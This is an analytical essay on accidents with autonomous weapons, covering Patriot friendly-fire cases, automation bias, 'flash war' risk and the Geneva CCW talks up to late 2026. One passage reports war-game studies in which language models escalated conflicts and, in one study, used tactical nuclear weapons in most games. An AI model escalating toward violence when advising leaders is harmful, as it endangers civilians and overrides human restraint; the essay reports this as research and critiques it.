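A weapon that fails less often can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose a supervised drone attacks a wrong target on one mission in 100, and its operator stops it after one shot. An unsupervised drone attacks wrong targets on only one mission in 1,000, but it fires all 20 missiles at them. Over 1,000 missions, the supervised drone hits ten wrong targets on average and the unsupervised one hits twenty, all in a single mission.

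A fleet makes this worse because identical drones run the same software and can all fail in the same conditions. Scharre points out that people make mistakes too, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

He argues that human control kept the Patriot shootdowns from becoming a larger accident. The day after the Tornado was lost, a battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed the radar. A fully autonomous Patriot might have gone on shooting at friendly aircraft. This is plausible, but the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, only after the Hornet was lost, ten days after the Tornado. Hawley says the withdrawal effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

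### More recent accidents

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times report cited by Staples (2026) in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, this seems to be the first documented case in the war of a weapon picking its target without human help. Investigators found a small commercial Nvidia computer in the wreckage and no antenna. The Russians had sent the drone to strike a petrol station, and its software selected propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to identify. The drone missed and hit a wall near where the victims were sheltering.

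People chose the place and the type of target, but the drone selected the particular object and nobody could call it off, so it meets UNIDIR's definition of an autonomous weapon. Whether the deaths were an accident in UNIDIR's sense depends on whom the attackers meant to harm, which cannot be determined from the wreckage. The drone seems to have missed its target rather than misidentified it, and a remotely piloted drone might have missed too. But because this drone had no link to an operator, nobody had the chance to see the people and abort the attack.

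The YFQ-42, a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft built by General Atomics, crashed during a trial in April 2026 because of a fault in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The software was flying the aircraft, and the fault had nothing to do with selecting targets. The crash still counts as a failure under UNIDIR's definition, so a list of "autonomous weapon failures" could easily mix very different risks.

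Friendly fire also continues for reasons that have little to do with new software. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's inquiry blamed a series of quick mistakes and a longer history of hurried training and faulty equipment. The British board had made similar criticisms in the Tornado case more than twenty years earlier.

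### Can people supervise the machine?

UNIDIR's case against relying on human supervisors starts from the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. In practice automation changes what people have to do, and often makes it harder. UNIDIR takes from David Woods, who studies how people work with automated systems, three conditions that together make "automation surprises" especially likely:

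- the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its human partner;
- the human's understanding of how the machine behaves has gaps;
- the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Hawley's account of the Hornet meets all three. The battery fired without a specific order. The officer either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot what "ready" would do. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

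Automation bias adds to the problem, because a supervisor who accepts the machine's answer is not really checking it. UNIDIR cites a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues of research on the bias, much of it in medicine. Across the pooled studies of software that advises clinicians, people who received wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who received none. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of unaided decisions were wrong, about 25% would be wrong with bad advice, and most would still be right.

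Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also affected how much they relied on AI.

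That result suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave operators worse off than no training or thorough training. It is not proof, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to training, and those who already know a lot about AI differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. A Patriot crew has a minute to decide and may believe that a missile is heading for them, which could make them check more carefully or not at all.

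Hawley's experience is consistent with the experiment. After the 1991 Gulf War the Army gave Patriot operators less training and staffed crews with less experienced people, while relying more on the automatic mode. Since 2003 it has taught them to question the system's classifications, using incidents like the two shootdowns. But crews still made the same sorts of mistake in operational tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. Hawley regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system", and is no longer sure what adequate training would be. People are bad at watching a screen for hours when almost nothing happens and then taking over in seconds.

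A good counterargument is that machines also prevent human mistakes. Scharre's example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. It automatically sets a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, and can do so more precisely than a person. A human operator still confirms each target. Hawley also accepts that a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once could not cope without a high degree of automation. In that case, keeping a person closely involved may let missiles through.

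Human supervision works best when people can see something the machine does not take into account. In the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a bomb towards the reported position of a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the bomb's camera became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple and diverted the bomb into an empty field. The Patriot crews had no such picture and were judging the computer's classification mainly from the computer's own display.

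UNIDIR claims only that human-machine teams would probably not be enough on their own to prevent lethal accidents, and the Patriot cases are sufficient evidence for that. They do not show whether a team has more accidents than a person or a machine alone. To find out, researchers would need to compare all three on the same task, with realistic numbers of friends, enemies and false alarms.

### Flash crashes and flash wars

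The accidents so far have involved one side's machines. The worry behind "flash war" is that two sides' machines might react to each other faster than either side's commanders could understand. The analogy is with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes.

American regulators traced the start of the crash to a program that was selling a very large number of stock index futures, which are contracts tied to share prices. The program sold in proportion to trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which increased the volume. The selling program then sold faster and prices fell further, though no program had to malfunction for this to happen. The sale finished in about twenty minutes, when it would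 normally have taken hours.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Scharre notes that researchers dispute the regulators' account, and that American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But according to most analyses, automated trading at least made the crash worse. After the crash, regulators introduced more "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too fast. On one day in August 2015, these tripped more than 1,000 times.

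Scharre writes that in war there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'" for both sides, as a stock exchange can for traders, so each military would have to build its own safeguards. It might be reluctant to use them, since pausing first could leave it exposed. Communication between enemies is also of limited help. When a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles in 1983, Moscow could have called Washington on the hotline, but a denial would have meant little because Washington would also have denied a real attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a malfunction.

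Scharre's most plausible scenario for a flash war begins with an armed autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis. It might fire on a legitimate military target when its own government did not want to start fighting. If the other side's weapons responded automatically, the exchange could spread before anyone established that the first shot was unintended.

The analogy is limited because trading programs can make thousands of trades in a few seconds at almost no cost, while drones take time to fly anywhere and eventually run out of missiles. These constraints give commanders some time. The comparison is closer for missile defence and cyber operations, where reactions can take seconds or less, than for tanks and ships. It also matters whether leaders treat the first exchange as an accident or an attack, something that can't be predicted from the stock market.

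### What war games add

RAND, an American research organisation, explored these decisions in a war game with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The players faced a future confrontation in East Asia in which both sides had widespread AI and autonomous systems. They set their systems to different levels of autonomy partly to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. UNIDIR did not consider the problem of signalling. A government may want to hand control to a machine precisely because the move looks hard to reverse.

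Later simulations replaced the players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run a world of eight fictional countries. All five showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. No model surrendered or accommodated its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence.

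These simulations are weak evidence about a real crisis. Nobody dies in them, and a designer decides what the players know, which moves they can make and how the other side's moves appear. Payne's 95% describes three models in his scenarios and is not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. Language models that advise a leader also do a different job from the software that guides a drone to a propane tank. RAND's game is closer to UNIDIR's subject because its players had to decide how much freedom to give their weapons, but a game can only show that a route to escalation is possible. How likely a real government is to take that route depends on orders, safeguards and political pressures that the players did not face.

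## What the Geneva talks took up

CCW states held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. Accidents were a minor subject at the 2016 meeting. A few invited experts touched on unintended risks, and UNIDIR held a side event that covered them at length. At the end of the week, delegates agreed on a list of issues for a future group to consider, including legal responsibility, ethics, arms races, proliferation, cyber operations and "military value and risks". Accidents were not listed separately, though a delegation could have raised them under the last heading.

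The Review Conference of December 2016 created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and told it to follow the April recommendations, according to the UN (2025) record of the group's mandate. UNIDIR's paper came out as that conference opened, so it can't have shaped the recommendations and is unlikely to have affected the decision to create the group.

In 2019 CCW states endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that risk assessments and mitigation measures "should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment cycle" of new weapons technology. The GGE's report that year also listed unintended engagements and loss of control among the risks to consider. This went further than the 2016 list, because states now accepted in writing that a weapon might do something its users did not intend. But the principle does not establish how much risk is acceptable, or who should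 check a government's assessment of its own weapon.

### From the December draft to the September report

In 2023 CCW states asked the GGE to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers much of what UNIDIR had raised nine years earlier. The GGE officially adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the meeting actually ended in the early hours of the next day, and describes the result as significantly watered down.

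The table compares the two texts. The September entries rely on Human Rights Watch's list of losses and on statements by the chair and delegations around the time of adoption. "Probably kept" means none of them reported a deletion.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended engagements | States should reduce the risk through understandable interfaces, instructions and training | Probably kept |
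| Automation bias | States should prevent and reduce it as far as possible | Probably kept; safeguards on bias were still in the text on 3 September |
| Testing | States should test weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand their limits | Measures to reduce risk kept, with a weaker requirement about understanding |
| Deactivation | People should be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it should disable itself, or both | Probably kept |
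| Machine learning | The weapon should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention | A provision on mission parameters was still in the text hours before adoption |
| Incidents | States must have internal ways to investigate possible violations of IHL | Probably kept, but shortened |

The December draft uses "should" for most of the safety measures, and mostly uses "must" and "prohibited" for duties that IHL already imposes. In *Box IV* (March 2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete a phrase that set the testing and bias measures apart from legal obligations. Türkiye took the opposite view. At the last formal meeting before adoption, its delegate said that even "must" referred only to obligations each state already had, according to the UN transcript.

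#### Predictability

The December draft did not use the word "predictability", and Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers at a January meeting regretted its absence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law and takes part in the talks as an observer. According to its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final report dropped all four requirements. Human Rights Watch blames late demands by certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

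The chair weakened a related provision on 3 September. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, the chair explained that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so states would instead ensure that a weapon's effects can be understood. The new wording is easier to comply with, because an engineer at the manufacturer might be able to understand a weapon that the officer launching it does not. UNIDIR was mainly worried about whether the officer understood it.

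A broader safeguard got further in the talks. The December draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report also restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL. These provisions address unpredictability only to the extent that existing law already did.

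#### What the measures would do

Under the December draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. This may be the draft's most useful measure against accidents, though UNIDIR did not propose it. The unsupervised drone in the earlier example goes wrong on one mission in 1,000 and then fires all 20 of its missiles at wrong targets. If its software allowed only two attacks per mission, it would hit an average of two wrong targets in 1,000 missions instead of 20. The drone would fail just as often, but the limit would work even if nobody had foreseen the fault. The limit has to be separate from whatever goes wrong, or the same fault could disable it.

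The provision on machine learning would only stop a weapon from extending its own search area or adding a new type of target during a mission. But UNIDIR's second observation also applies to a network that stops learning before launch, which can keep to its mission parameters and still mistake an ambulance for a military truck. The draft addresses that danger through testing, but UNIDIR doubted that testing could ever cover enough situations.

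The "and/or" in the wording on deactivation allows a weapon with no radio link if it can disable itself. A drone like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia might comply if it had a timer. The timer would stop it from flying indefinitely but would not let anyone call off an attack after seeing people near the target.

The December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects, but this limit was dropped before the final week, and the ICRC objected that the July draft lacked it. The ICRC wanted the weapons used only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. UNIDIR had also used a bus full of civilians to illustrate what a weapon might fail to recognise. The ICRC's rule would avoid much of that problem because the weapon would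 not have to determine whether a bus was a military target.

The report's description of an autonomous weapon may have become wider. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that the new wording could include sensors and analytical software in a loose network. UNIDIR had warned in 2016 that definitions might miss software that chooses targets before launch. The new wording could cover some of that software, although the chair said the change made no real difference to the meaning.

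### Accidents outside the law of war

UNIDIR wanted states to discuss accidents whether or not they broke IHL. The December draft addresses only some of these accidents. Its provision on investigations covers "incidents with the use of [lethal autonomous weapons] that may involve violations of IHL". That would include many strikes that kill civilians by mistake, since a government may have to investigate before it knows whether a violation occurred.

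It would probably not include the two Patriot shootdowns, because IHL mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the enemy's wounded, and does not generally prohibit a force from killing its own personnel by mistake. It also would not cover the earlier example of the mechanic. A near miss that hurts nobody might go uninvestigated too, although near misses such as the one at Davis-Besse often reveal a danger before it causes harm.

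The word "internal" limits the provision further. Each state would investigate its own incidents without having to tell anyone else, so two countries using similar software could suffer the same accident in turn. Militaries have a reason to keep their findings secret, because an enemy who learns how a weapon fails also learns how to make it fail. On 3 September the chair cut one of the closing paragraphs, probably this one, to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters.

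The draft's provision on unintended engagements is broader, because shooting down a friendly aircraft is an unintended engagement even when it is lawful. States would therefore be politically committed to reducing the risk of such events but would have no duty to investigate them. The final report moved further from what UNIDIR wanted. Human Rights Watch says the report narrows the scope from all international law to IHL alone and removes references to design and development, which the 2019 principle named as stages for assessing risk.

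The December draft does not mention escalation, but General Assembly resolution 80/57, adopted in 2025, does. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called that year's resolution on autonomous weapons "a modest approach" designed to support the GGE without prejudging its outcome. Such resolutions do not bind states. This division of subjects is understandable because the CCW deals mostly with what weapons do to people, while the General Assembly deals with international security in general. But it left the GGE's draft without a counterpart to a stock exchange's circuit breakers, such as an agreed way for two militaries to pause when their machines start firing at each other.

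### Prohibit, or review and test?

The ICRC's central concern is that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where, as it argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Since 2021 it has recommended that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its argument resembles UNIDIR's, but UNIDIR was concerned with weapons that depart from what people intended. The ICRC's objection applies even when nothing goes wrong, because the user's intention may have been too vague to begin with. For example, a loitering weapon that works perfectly can attack a radar that its user never knew was there.

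Stop Killer Robots comes closer to UNIDIR's position when it warns about complex systems that nobody can reliably test. One observer at the January consultation asked for a prohibition on unpredictable systems. The argument is that if testing cannot show that a weapon is safe, governments should not be free to use it just because it passed a test.

Other states prefer to rely on existing law and their own procedures. Olivia Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty because it considers IHL a sufficient framework. A senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records that the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2025 after supporting a similar one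 the year before. Russia told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and that states should decide for themselves how to control them, according to the UN transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The United States gave the most detailed account of those advantages in a 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits. It argued that weapons could disable themselves before they harmed civilians, that automated targeting might be more accurate than human targeting, and that machines could reduce the need to shoot at once in self-defence. The Tornado shootdown supports the last point. If no one had been at the battery that fired, a commander might have accepted the risk of waiting until the computer reclassified the aircraft.

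That argument shows that autonomy can prevent some accidents, which UNIDIR's paper gives no reason to deny, but not that a particular weapon will prevent more than it causes. National testing could supply evidence of this, and the country that built a weapon has the best access to its software and records. But that country's government usually wants the weapon in service, and foreign governments can't check its results. Not all states have a treaty duty to conduct the legal reviews described in Article 36. Türkiye and the United States are not parties to the protocol that contains it, though American policy requires such reviews.

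Alexander Blanchard, Claudio Novelli and colleagues (2025) develop something like UNIDIR's second option in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They borrow a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Assessors would consider the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and how responses might change the danger. They would then place each risk on a matrix of likelihood and severity, with thresholds for what is tolerable. States and other affected groups would deliberate to set the thresholds.

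This goes further than the 2019 principle, because a bad result could have consequences. It would also make governments say openly how much accidental harm they will accept. But according to normal accident theory, people cannot estimate the likelihood of a system accident well in advance. Blanchard and colleagues use qualitative judgements rather than precise probabilities, which helps, but an assessor may still rate a danger as low because nobody has imagined it. The group also acknowledges that it is hard to decide whose tolerance for risk should count. A state that buys a weapon may accept risks that fall mainly on civilians in another country.

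### The November 2026 Review Conference

Support for negotiations grew during the GGE's last year. Stop Killer Robots counted 42 states behind a joint call in September 2025, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 a year later. Seventy of those 76 were CCW parties, about 55% of the treaty's 128. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure during the Review Conference in November, but supporting a binding instrument is not quite the same as supporting negotiations on a particular text. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

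The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text at about two that morning still provided for states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and considers the result a failure. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports it more hopefully, as a path towards an agreement.

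The GGE will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should bind states, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞. The result could therefore still be a treaty or guidelines. UNIDIR's least demanding option, getting accidents onto the agenda, has largely come about, at least for accidents that might break IHL, but its first option, a ban or moratorium, has not.

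### Did the paper influence the talks?

No state paper or GGE report is known to cite UNIDIR's 2016 paper. By itself, that is weak evidence that the paper didn't influence the talks, because diplomatic texts rarely cite sources for their ideas, and the December draft has no references. The ICRC's 2026 working paper does have footnotes, which cite the ICRC's own position, the GGE's drafts and the UN human rights office, but not UNIDIR.

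The December draft refers to "unintended engagements", a phrase used in the 2012 American directive rather than in UNIDIR's paper. The directive also called for the same remedies as the draft, namely interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, training and doctrine. The phrase was still current in American policy writing when a CNAS paper (2021) proposed principles to reduce the probability of "loss of control of the system or unintended engagements". Scharre had written about both dangers for the same think tank before UNIDIR published its paper.

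Other provisions come from different sources. Mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation come from the CCW's 1996 rules on landmines, and the 2018 American working paper recommended them for autonomous weapons. In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits on targets, duration and area, along with timely deactivation. Automation bias was an established topic in aviation and medicine long before it came up in Geneva, and UNIDIR and Scharre both helped bring it into the debate on autonomous weapons.

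Ideas more distinctive of UNIDIR's paper are a better test. The December draft contains none of those such as the inevitability of accidents, the danger of backups, the operator as scapegoat, and the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. Its provisions on responsibility come close to what UNIDIR criticised, since they keep humans accountable without requiring that a particular operator could have prevented the accident. The draft does call for training and understandable interfaces, which would make blaming the operator somewhat fairer.

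The paper may still have influenced the talks indirectly. Delegates could have heard its argument at the April 2016 side event, and several of the experts who helped UNIDIR kept writing about these weapons. In 2021 UNIDIR published a guide relating its research to the GGE's work, but the guide reflects what the institute thought relevant and doesn't show what delegations used. UNIDIR's later research also makes any influence hard to trace, because someone who learned about unpredictable weapons from the institute might have read *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), its report on predictability in military AI, and never seen the 2016 paper.

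UNIDIR had access to the people drafting the text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops that UNIDIR ran for delegates during the GGE's final session, on 31 August and the next three mornings. Delegates worked through realistic scenarios in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons and considered whether each use would comply with IHL.
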